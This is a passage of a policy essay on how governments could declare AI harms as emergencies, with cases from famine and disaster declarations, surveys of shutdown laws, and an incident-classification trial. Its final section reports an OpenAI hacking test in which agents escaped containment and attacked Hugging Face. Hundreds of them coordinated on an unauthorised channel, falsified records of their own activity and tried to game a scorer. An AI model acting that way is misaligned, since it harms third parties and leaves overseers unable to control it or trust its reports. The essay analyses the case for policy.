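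Israel set out its full case in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli military agency that coordinates aid to Gaza. The IPC Famine Review Committee answered many of the objections that December in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025).

| Issue | Israel's argument | Reply |
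|---|---|---|
| Malnutrition threshold | A threshold of 15% by arm measurement is much easier to reach than the usual 30% by weight and height; the equivalent for the region is about 23% | Nine surveys from the region support 15%, and the committee has used it for Gaza since March 2024 |
| Choice of children | Many came from hospitals and feeding programmes, so they did not represent the population | Screening often leaves out children already in treatment and includes many who receive extra food, so it probably understates malnutrition |
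| Published data | The annex did not match the charts, and the full July data then available gave a rate of 12.2% | The database changed almost daily, and small differences between versions did not affect the classification |
| Food surveys | One survey gave 36% and another 12%, but the committee emphasised the higher | The IPC combines several kinds of evidence and does not rely on one survey |
| Deaths | A famine in Gaza City would cause 100 to 200 deaths a day from malnutrition, far more than anyone had recorded | Alex de Waal, a famine specialist, accepted that the death figures might be "somewhat soft" but defended the method |

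The dispute over the malnutrition threshold depends on the ratio between malnutrition rates measured by weight and height and those measured by arm. The committee calculated that this ratio is typically 1.9 in the region. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives about 16%, close to the 15% it used. Israel calculated a ratio of 1.3, which gives 23%. The committee accepted that different methods of calculating the ratio can give somewhat different results, so this was a real technical disagreement.

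Israel's claim that the IPC changed its rules for Gaza is much weaker. The IPC told The Jewish Chronicle that it had used arm measurements in famine findings in South Sudan in 2020 and Sudan in 2024. In *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says*, Thomas reports that De Waal also said the thresholds had not changed. The committee used the 15% threshold in all five of its reviews of Gaza, and in four it did not place malnutrition in the worst class. If the committee had chosen the threshold to guarantee a famine finding, it would probably have made one sooner.

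The criticism of the published data is stronger. According to Israel, the IPC acknowledged on 30 August that the figures in the annex were not the ones it had analysed. Even if the difference was harmless, the committee made its finding harder to check by not publishing the right data from the start.

The dispute over deaths was partly about whether "reasonable evidence" was enough. JNS reported de Waal's view that the committee's approach to mortality was reasonable. Israel answered that the word "famine" loses its meaning without evidence of mass deaths. An authority that accepts inferred evidence should expect this objection and state which threshold it has inferred was met.

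In December 2025, after a ceasefire and an increase in supplies, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was in famine. COGAT rejected that assessment too, saying the data had serious gaps, according to Reporter.gr's *Ενδείξεις υποχώρησης του λιμού στη Γάζα*. The committee observed that supplies had repeatedly increased after its warnings, and that malnutrition had then eased. A successful warning can therefore look like a false alarm, as could an AI declaration that persuaded hospitals to stop using a faulty system before many patients died.

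### Votes and disaster declarations

Most of the evidence of pressure to declare comes from studies of disaster declarations in the United States. In *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel (2003) studied disaster declarations in each state from 1991 to 1999, along with spending by FEMA, the federal disaster agency. They found that presidents declared disasters more often in states that mattered to them politically, and that spending was higher in states with members on the congressional committees that oversaw FEMA. They estimated that nearly half of disaster relief was explained by politics instead of need.

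In *Political Disaster* (2011), Andrew Reeves compared states between 1981 and 2004 and estimated that a highly competitive state could expect twice as many presidential disaster declarations as an uncompetitive one. The pattern appeared after the Stafford Act of 1988 expanded the president's powers over disasters. Reeves also estimated that one declaration earned a president more than one percentage point of the vote in that state, which would be a strong incentive in a close election.

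Both estimates depend on measuring need correctly, which is difficult. Storms that cause the same damage may overwhelm one state but not another. A model that omits such differences may attribute their effects to politics. "Nearly half" is therefore best read as an estimate that depends on the models used, not as a measured share of wasted money.

Counts of declarations can also mislead because governors usually have to request them first. Suppose a politically competitive state and an uncompetitive one each have ten similar floods. The competitive state's governor requests help eight times, the other governor requests it four times, and the president approves three-quarters of the requests from each. The competitive state gets six declarations and the other gets three, although the president treated them equally. Later researchers have examined refused requests as well as approved ones but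 have not settled how much favouritism remains. Even so, the change after 1988 is some evidence that discretion matters.

Favouritism is most likely to affect borderline cases, where an official could defend either decision. These studies don't show that presidents declare disasters that didn't happen. Early AI cases may often be borderline, because investigators will disagree about both the cause and the size of the harm.

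### Who would gain or lose from an AI declaration

No government is known to have formally declared an AI harm catastrophic, so any account of the pressures on such a decision relies partly on inference from what people have said and done about AI in general.

A developer would probably lose the most from a declaration that named its model. Injured people could cite the finding in court, customers might leave, and investors would react. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, relayed a report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. At a $1.4 trillion valuation, a 1% fall would cost OpenAI's shareholders $14 billion. A company selling shares would therefore have a reason to ask officials to delay the declaration.

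Developers have also asked for more regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators and coordination on the pace of progress. These positions are only weak evidence that either company would accept a declaration about its own product, because general rules also bind competitors, while a declaration might damage one company and send its customers to another. A developer might welcome a declaration about a rival's model for the same reason.

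Governments that host large AI companies have similar reasons to avoid a declaration. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI* (2026) that President Trump made this promise in September 2026. His administration had urged Congress in March to override state AI safety laws, according to an opinion column in The Progressive. Neither the promise nor the request concerned declaring an AI disaster, and Trump also signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies on the day he made the promise. Still, an official in his administration could reasonably expect a declaration against a leading American model to be unwelcome.

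The Soviet Union's response to Chernobyl shows how a host government can play down a disaster. The Option Space recounts that Moscow acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days after it happened, and did not disclose the full extent of the damage until August. Sweden could measure the fallout itself, but foreign governments would find it much harder to detect a loss of control inside an AI company, because the evidence would be in the company's own logs.

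A rival state might exaggerate the same event to discredit a foreign competitor or justify banning its products. It would have reason not to if its own companies sold similar systems, because the precedent could be used against them. Other countries would probably discount its finding unless it published evidence they could check.

A regulator could gain staff, money and legal powers from a declaration, so it could overstate harm from an unregulated product. But if it had supervised the system that caused the harm, as the EU's AI Office might have, it could understate the harm to protect its own record.

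Campaigners who want stricter rules have a reason to support a declaration. The Option Space reports that many experts on AI governance expect a "warning shot", an event that makes extreme risks seem real, to lead to new policy. People who believe this could be tempted to call an ambiguous accident a warning shot. But the same article concludes, from a comparison of cases such as Chernobyl and the ozone hole, that clear attribution is one of the conditions that make an international agreement more likely. Blaming AI on weak evidence could therefore set the campaigners back.

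### Safeguards and how they have performed

An automatic trigger leaves officials less room for favouritism. The US drought rule is nearly automatic and works quickly. The famine thresholds are also fixed in advance, but in Gaza the dispute shifted to how analysts had measured malnutrition. Developers could similarly dispute which injuries an AI authority counts or how it estimates the number of users, so the authority should also settle its measures and conversion factors in advance.

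A trigger also fails when nobody can collect the data. The Famine Review Committee judged conditions in North Gaza to be similar to or worse than those in Gaza Governorate, but left the area unclassified for lack of evidence. An authority could instead publish a status such as "suspected, evidence withheld" and name the company or government that refused access. This would discourage refusals, though it would not prove the harm.

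Deadlines have a mixed record. The WHO's 48-hour limit for reaching agreement with an affected country did not help in 2014, because senior staff discouraged starting the process. The US Treasury had no deadline for classifying the Boston bombing and never decided. It would help to count the deadline from the day the experts deliver their findings, but there must also be a rule for what happens if the minister does nothing. Treating silence as a refusal would let the minister block a declaration by not acting, while treating it as a declaration could shut down a harmless system. A sensible compromise is to issue a public warning if the deadline passes without a decision, but grant no emergency powers.

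Publishing advice and dissent makes it harder to hide political reasons for a decision, though it does not end disputes. The WHO's report on its divided mpox committee let outsiders see that the Director-General had acted without a consensus. Because the Famine Review Committee published its reasons, Israel could examine them closely, which led to two rounds of clarification. Neither side persuaded the other, but other governments could compare the arguments. The main drawback is that experts may face personal attacks or, as in Myanmar, physical danger. If members were at real risk, a committee could publish a dissenting argument without naming its author.

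An AI panel should be independent of both developers and funders. Sudan's government delayed a famine finding partly because it headed the analysis group, so no developer should chair, or have a veto over, a panel judging its own model. FEWS NET's experts did not work for the parties to the war, but their funder had a political interest. Funders of an AI panel should commit money for several years and have no power to withdraw its reports.

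Choosing people without strong opinions is harder. Israel objected to some Famine Review Committee members' public political statements, which are a separate issue from financial conflicts of interest. Many experts on advanced AI have worked for a developer, held shares in one or publicly called for AI development to slow down. Excluding all of them could leave too few people who understand the evidence. It would be more practical to bar anyone with a current financial stake, disclose members' other ties and public positions, and include people who disagree.

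The least tested safeguard is a duty to explain a decision not to declare. The WHO did something similar in January 2020, when it published its committee's divided views on the new coronavirus and explained why it was not yet declaring an emergency. The committee met again a week later, and the Director-General then declared an emergency. The public explanation gave critics something specific to challenge and made the decision easy to revisit, though it did not prevent the delay.

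In June 2014, the WHO did not explain why it had not declared a health emergency, while its staff were privately discussing mining and the pilgrimage to Mecca. Officials would have found it hard to publish "could be seen as a hostile act" as a reason, but they might have offered a technical excuse instead, such as the argument about porous borders. An AI authority should therefore have to answer each of its experts' main findings, say what new evidence would change its decision, and set a date to review the case.

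## What a declaration permits, and how it ends

A government declaring an AI emergency today would rely mostly on laws written for storms, wars and epidemics. Many of these laws would help pay for the damage, but few would let an official stop the AI system causing it. In late 2026, lawmakers in California and Congress were considering whether to create that power and how to limit it.

### Fire, flood or explosion

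The main US law on federal disaster aid, the *Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act* (the Stafford Act), lets the president declare either a "major disaster" or an "emergency". A major disaster is a natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane or drought, or "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". The damage must also be severe enough to need federal help on top of what the state can provide. An emergency is any occasion on which the president decides that a state needs federal help to save lives, protect property or public health, or avert a catastrophe. Almost anything could qualify as an emergency, but an emergency declaration brings less aid than a major disaster declaration, according to FEMA's *Stafford Act* training page.

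The words "regardless of cause" apply only to fires, floods and explosions. If an AI agent opened a dam's gates and flooded a valley, the flood could qualify as a major disaster, but poisoning the valley's drinking water probably could not.

In April 2014, officials began taking water for Flint, Michigan, from the Flint River without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. The governor asked for federal help in January 2016. President Obama declared an emergency but refused to declare a major disaster, because the contamination was neither a natural catastrophe nor a fire, flood or explosion. The emergency declaration provided water and filters for an initial 90 days. Federal law caps aid for an emergency at $5 million unless the president finds that more is needed, and the governor had asked for far more.

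Flint might have qualified under the older law. Until 1988, the lists of events in both definitions ended with "or other catastrophe", which could cover any kind of man-made disaster. That year Congress replaced the list for emergencies with the open-ended wording, according to a note published by the US Government Publishing Office. Congress also limited the man-made events that count as major disasters to fires, floods and explosions.

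The COVID-19 pandemic extended the other half of the definition, natural catastrophes, to disease. The Act does not list disease among them, but it introduces its list with the word "including", so a disease can still qualify. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, had already examined the problem in *Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster*. In March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency and then began approving major disaster declarations, and by mid-April every state had one. The same reasoning might cover a virus that someone engineered with a chatbot's help, because it would spread as a natural one does, but it would be much harder to apply to a wave of attacks on hospital computers.

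An event with an eligible cause may still not qualify for a declaration because of the kind of damage it does. FEMA's advice to the president depends mainly on the cost of damage to public infrastructure relative to the state's population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism*. An attack that killed many people but damaged few public buildings might therefore not qualify. The same is true of deaths caused by an AI system that recommended fatal drug doses.

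Neither an emergency declaration nor a major disaster declaration lets the president order an AI company to do anything. The president can declare an emergency before harm occurs, because the definition of an emergency includes averting a threat. FEMA notes that a major disaster declaration requires a request from a governor or tribal leader, but the president can declare some emergencies without one.

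### Laws that could stop a system

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency, but the emergency powers come from other laws, which the president must name. For AI, the most useful of these laws would probably be the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It covers an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and it lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents have used it since 2015 to freeze the assets of foreign hackers.

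A president could use IEEPA to stop an American cloud company from hosting a foreign developer's model, but not to shut down an American model with American customers. The law also exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020 that exemption helped TikTok persuade courts to block a ban on its app, and a foreign chatbot company could make a similar argument.

State governors may have more freedom. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in October 2026 that many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. A declaration often lets the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor might try to commandeer a data centre and switch it off, but the developer could argue that the power to use property does not include the power to disable it. No court is known to have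 decided the question.

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is clearer. It defines an emergency by the damage it threatens, including loss of life and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, so an AI system could easily cause one. If the need is urgent and existing law may be too weak or too slow, ministers may make temporary regulations that prohibit "specified activities". They could presumably ban the use of a particular model in Britain, though they could not switch off servers abroad. Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19, for which Parliament passed a separate law.

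Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, even when there is no emergency. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the most direct existing power over a model, but the Commission would normally evaluate the model first, which could take too long during a fast-moving attack.

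| Law | AI harms that could fit | Could it stop or limit a system? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act, major disaster | Natural catastrophes; fires, floods and explosions from any cause | No, it pays for aid | No fixed date |
| Stafford Act, emergency | Almost any, if a state needs federal help | No, it pays for more limited aid | No fixed date |
| National Emergencies Act with IEEPA | Threats that come largely from abroad | Only by blocking dealings that involve foreigners | After a year, unless the president renews it |
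| State emergency laws | Often any man-made threat to life or property | Possibly, but untested for AI | Varies by state |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Threats of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Yes, within the UK | Regulations lapse after 30 days, or 7 days after ministers present them if Parliament does not approve |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breaches of the Act or serious systemic risk | Yes, for general-purpose models in the EU | No fixed date |

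### The case for shutdown authority

An April 2026 column in The Progressive argued that governments need legal authority, fixed in advance, to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins. California makes developers report critical incidents, but no state body has a specific power to act on the reports. If legislators waited until a disaster to grant that power, they might spend weeks debating it.

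Companies can stop their own systems, and they sometimes slow development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. But a voluntary pause does not protect people if a company denies the danger or can no longer control its system.

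Several proposals would fill this gap.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | An incident that the bill covers |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
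| SAFE AI Act | Not yet clear | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape |

California's plan comes from a panel that Governor Gavin Newsom convened in September 2026, two years after he vetoed a bill with a similar "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state would intervene only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

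*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes Anthropic's draft, under which the government would have to persuade a judge before shutting down a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own models hard to shut down, but the idea is reasonable. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and a mistaken shutdown could cut off hospitals as well as chatbot users. But the developer would hold most of the evidence, so the government might have little to show a judge on the first day. California's order of events is better for an attack that is already spreading, and Anthropic's is better for a risk that officials expect in a few weeks.

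The AI Kill Switch Act has gaps in its coverage. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to expose a system's weaknesses. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a repeat of it. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "the system" means the particular model, a new one could be exempt in its first months, when people know least about its dangers.

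A company that defied an emergency order under the bill would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The maximum penalty would ruin a company earning $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay it and keep operating.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an industry blog post, warns that the power to shut down a model means little if nobody has tested the procedure or worked out which other systems depend on the model. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, California's panel recommends that shutdown plans cover cloud providers and that independent testers regularly check whether a model can resist being switched off. Officials should also plan for steps short of a shutdown. The Open Forum article on Australia's crisis planning suggests limiting who can use a model,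 changing its settings, returning to an earlier version or isolating the affected systems.

None of these proposals was law at the end of November 2026. The California recommendations need legislation, which Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Lawmakers were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The SAFE AI Act was only an outline, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing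 of any law as uncertain under a divided government.

Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would apply without an emergency. Introduced in September, it would pause the development of advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. Supporters could argue that an emergency power comes too late for a system that nobody can control. Critics argue that slowing American developers would help foreign competitors.

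### The case for narrow powers

The Cato Institute accepts that governors may need emergency powers against AI in rare cases. Its concern is that public fear could make these powers routine, and it proposes three main limits:

- a governor should need objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved;
- a declaration should lapse quickly, for example after 14 days, unless the legislature ratifies it;
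- it should expire after a fixed period, with a new vote and new evidence for each renewal, and permit only the powers that legislators have listed for AI incidents.

Recent history supports setting the limits early. During the pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits. Cato argues that these reforms became needlessly partisan because they came after governors had already used the powers.

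Cato also claims that its proposed limits would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis. This is true of the second and third limits but doubtful for the first, because Cato says a lab's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. If a developer lost control of a model on its own servers, its warning might be the only evidence available that day.

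A very short first order would solve most of this problem, because an official needs less evidence to justify a shorter order. Suppose stopping a model costs $200 million a day and, if the danger is real, an order of any length would prevent $10 billion in losses. The minimum probability of real danger that would justify each order is C/(C + L), where C is the cost of a false order and L is the $10 billion.

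| Length of order | Cost if the danger is not real | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $0.6 billion | 6% |
| 14 days | $2.8 billion | 22% |
| 90 days | $18 billion | 64% |

A company's own warning could easily justify a three-day stop while independent experts examined the system, but it would rarely justify committing to 90 days. Cato's conditions therefore seem right for continuing an order but too strict for starting one.

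California's panel and Cato disagree less than the term "kill switch" suggests. The panel wants court review and the least restrictive measure, and Cato wants rules in place before a crisis. They differ mainly over how much an official must know before acting and whether the legislature must approve the measures that follow.

### Ending an emergency

An expiry date does little to limit an emergency if the person who declared it can keep renewing it alone. National emergencies in the US lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency over the border with Mexico, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress could not reach the two-thirds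 majorities needed to override him. The health secretary could likewise keep renewing the opioid emergency alone, 90 days at a time.

Someone other than the official requesting a renewal should therefore have to approve it, and the official should have to present evidence gathered since the last renewal. For an AI system, this might be a new incident, a test in which the fault reappeared, or proof that the developer had not finished repairing the system. The severity of the original harm would not be enough, because it doesn't change and could be used to justify renewals indefinitely.

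Officials should state the conditions for recovery when they declare, before the developer starts lobbying for a lower standard. A condition such as "the developer has fixed the problem" is too vague. If a model made a fatal error once in every 1,000 attempts, a reasonable condition might be 95% confidence that the new rate is below 1 in 10,000. That would take about 30,000 test runs without an error, in settings similar to real use. 500 error-free runs would show very little, since even the faulty version would pass 500 runs about 60% of the time.

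The restrictions can also end in stages. Japan kept its 2011 nuclear emergency declaration in force for more than a decade, but from 2014 it lifted evacuation orders one area at a time. If an AI agent had attacked hospital networks, officials could first let it answer questions, then let it use tools under supervision, and finally restore its internet access. If it failed at one stage, they could return it to the previous stage without a new declaration. Officials would be more willing to ease restrictions this way, because they could correct a mistake more easily.

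Help for victims may need to last longer than emergency powers over the AI system. Flint's federal emergency ended in August 2016, but the replacement of its lead pipes continued for years. A law could end the power to restrict a model once the model is safe but continue to fund victims' medical care. The WHO ends an emergency when the event no longer meets its definition, which is a better test for ending powers than for ending aid.

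If an investigation clears the system, officials should withdraw the declaration and publish the reason, because letting the declaration expire would leave a false finding on record. A shutdown order should also require the developer to preserve the model and its settings, so that the system can be restored if it proves harmless or studied if it proves dangerous.

### Harm that cannot be reversed

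Some dangers never pass, such as those from a model whose weights have been stolen. An order to the developer cuts off paying customers, but the thief can keep running the copy and give it to others. According to Al Bayan, California's panel admits that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could force companies to surrender their technology for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, but even then officials could destroy only the copies they found.

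Emergency powers are therefore most useful before the copying is complete. Disconnecting a server for a few hours on a slight suspicion of theft might be worthwhile, while shutting it down for a month after a confirmed theft might achieve almost nothing. Reporting rules should reflect this, but *California SB 53* (2025) covers stolen weights only after a death or injury, by which time the copies could be anywhere, and even the five-day limit in the EU's Code of Practice is long enough to copy the weights many times.

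An emergency declared over stolen model weights should end when emergency powers can no longer achieve anything that ordinary law cannot. Keeping it in force until the danger has passed would make it permanent. While it lasts, officials could warn the organisations most at risk, give software companies time to fix weaknesses the model can exploit, and ask cloud companies to look for copies. Afterwards, the government could keep a public record of the theft, with no special powers attached, and review it every year. The risk might fall as defences improved, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might stay dangerous for decades. If a copy caused a new attack, officials could declare a new emergency on the evidence of that attack.

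## The rules applied to real and hypothetical cases

Rules for classifying AI harm are hard to judge until someone applies them to particular events. In 2026, Gomez and colleagues applied their own eight-criterion test to ten incidents, and knew of no earlier attempt to apply such criteria to real AI incidents. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a harder test of the laws. A Californian official said it fell below the state's threshold, and legal experts disagree about whether the EU's rules applied, yet it fits the US federal definition almost perfectly.

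### How the eight-criterion test works

An assessor takes the criteria in this order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing rule exclude the incident, for example because the use was military?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of it?
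4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Do countries need to work together to contain it?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault other systems or countries may share?

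The test has three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate their response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. An incident that meets the third criterion escalates immediately. Any other incident has to reach level 4 and spread across borders to escalate. Less severe incidents lead to an alert if they matter to other countries or are informative near misses, and the assessor discards the rest.

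Gomez and colleagues chose the criteria from 27 candidates. They left out whether anyone intended the harm, because responders can rarely tell early on and it does not affect whether countries need to coordinate.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
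| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
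| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a future school shooter | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

The trial produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards. One case was discarded because military use was outside the scope. The school shooting was discarded because AI was a way of detecting the danger, not a cause of it, and the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

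The ricin result is the most worrying of these, because the test produced the same outcome for an unconfirmed cause as for a disproved one. If investigators later found that a chatbot had helped the plotters, the case would meet the third criterion and escalate at once. Assessors already record their confidence in the cause, so they could keep such a case open as "suspected" until someone has checked the logs.

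### Escalating without reaching level 4

Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions of them together reach 4 or 5. They report that both the deepfake case and the psychological harm case escalated because of their severity after the individual harms were grouped under the fourth criterion.

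However, they report that neither case reached level 4 in any category when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity did not fit those descriptions. Both cases scored 3 in several categories, and the test has no rule for combining categories.

On a strict reading of the rule, both cases should have led to alerts, and the trial would have produced three escalations, four alerts and three discards. The authors seem to have relied on their own judgement that the total harm was severe, supported by the strong reaction from regulators. They may well be right about the harm, but another team could apply the same rule and reach a different outcome, which a written rule is supposed to prevent. A rule that raised the level by one when several categories scored 3 would have produced the same escalations and made the reason for them explicit.

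Other results are also hard to derive from the published summary of the test. The espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected and disrupted, qualified for immediate escalation, although it did not obviously involve a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control. The Russian campaigns qualified for escalation partly because their effects were irreversible, but the summary does not specify what outcome irreversibility should lead to. A companion paper contains the full criteria and may resolve some of these doubts.

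The trial was also small, and the people who designed the test chose the incidents and applied the criteria themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge the same facts differently and recommend exercises with a wider group. There was no independent set of right answers, so the trial can reveal unclear criteria but can't measure how often the test is wrong. Even if all ten results were correct and the incidents were a random sample, the error rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

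They mistakenly write that, under California's SB 53, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes property damage. The definition for developers' reports requires a death or bodily injury. The property damage wording comes from the part of the law that protects whistleblowers, as the legal site FindLaw shows. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a theft that the company has no duty to report.

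The laws would also classify the Grok case differently. Making sexual images of real people without their consent probably infringes rights that EU law protects, so it could be a serious incident under the EU's rules. California's definition would probably not cover it, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it and the harm was not physical. The US federal definition probably would not cover it either, because users asked for the images.

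### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has released a version of it to the public. The other was a research model for internal use only. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

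About 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer would grade their tests. Its investigators had over a thousand transcripts but only six days at OpenAI's offices. To analyse the material, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

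#### The US federal definition

The intrusion meets every part of the definition of an "SI control incident". Agents took significant actions that compromised OpenAI's controls, and neither OpenAI nor an attacker had told them to. OpenAI had asked them to hack only targets inside the test.

Some agents gave orders to others. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent. If that coordinator was an "adversarial source", the agents that obeyed it were acting on instructions. This would not change the classification, because the definition requires only one agent to act on its own initiative, and nobody instructed the coordinator.

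An earlier event would also have qualified. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents in a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and fixed several weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

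The federal agencies did not publish their definition until October. Under their practices, as summarised by the National Law Review, an operator should restart its agents only after checking, for example by replaying the earlier incident, that the stronger controls would have caught it. Nobody can know whether such a check would have stopped the July attack, but the case shows the value of a definition that can be met before anyone outside the company is harmed.

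#### California

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident seem not to apply. No one is known to have stolen the models' weights. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The damage appears to have been far below the thresholds for a catastrophic risk.

The remaining kind is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered its elements shortly after the disclosure, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but that exclusion probably did not apply here because OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception. The hardest element to satisfy was a "materially increased catastrophic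 risk".

METR's report supplied some of the missing evidence a month later. Agents had researched how to alter records of their own activity, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. Deception is therefore much easier to establish than it was in July. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than its "controls or monitoring".

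The risk element is debatable. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days to break into a real company, which suggests that a more destructive group could do serious damage. But these agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and no injuries are known.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, came closest to giving the hack an official classification. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, he said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was describing a company's duty to report, not the severity of the harm. METR published its evidence of falsified records 16 days later, so the office has good reason to reconsider the question of deception. It should also publish which elements it believes are missing.

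State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his stricter bill would have covered the intrusion. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI opposed the vetoed bill but now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

#### The EU

The four harms in the EU's definition are hard to establish here. No death or injury is known, and a temporary compromise of Hugging Face would not be an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The repair costs could count as serious harm to property, but the Act does not give a threshold amount.

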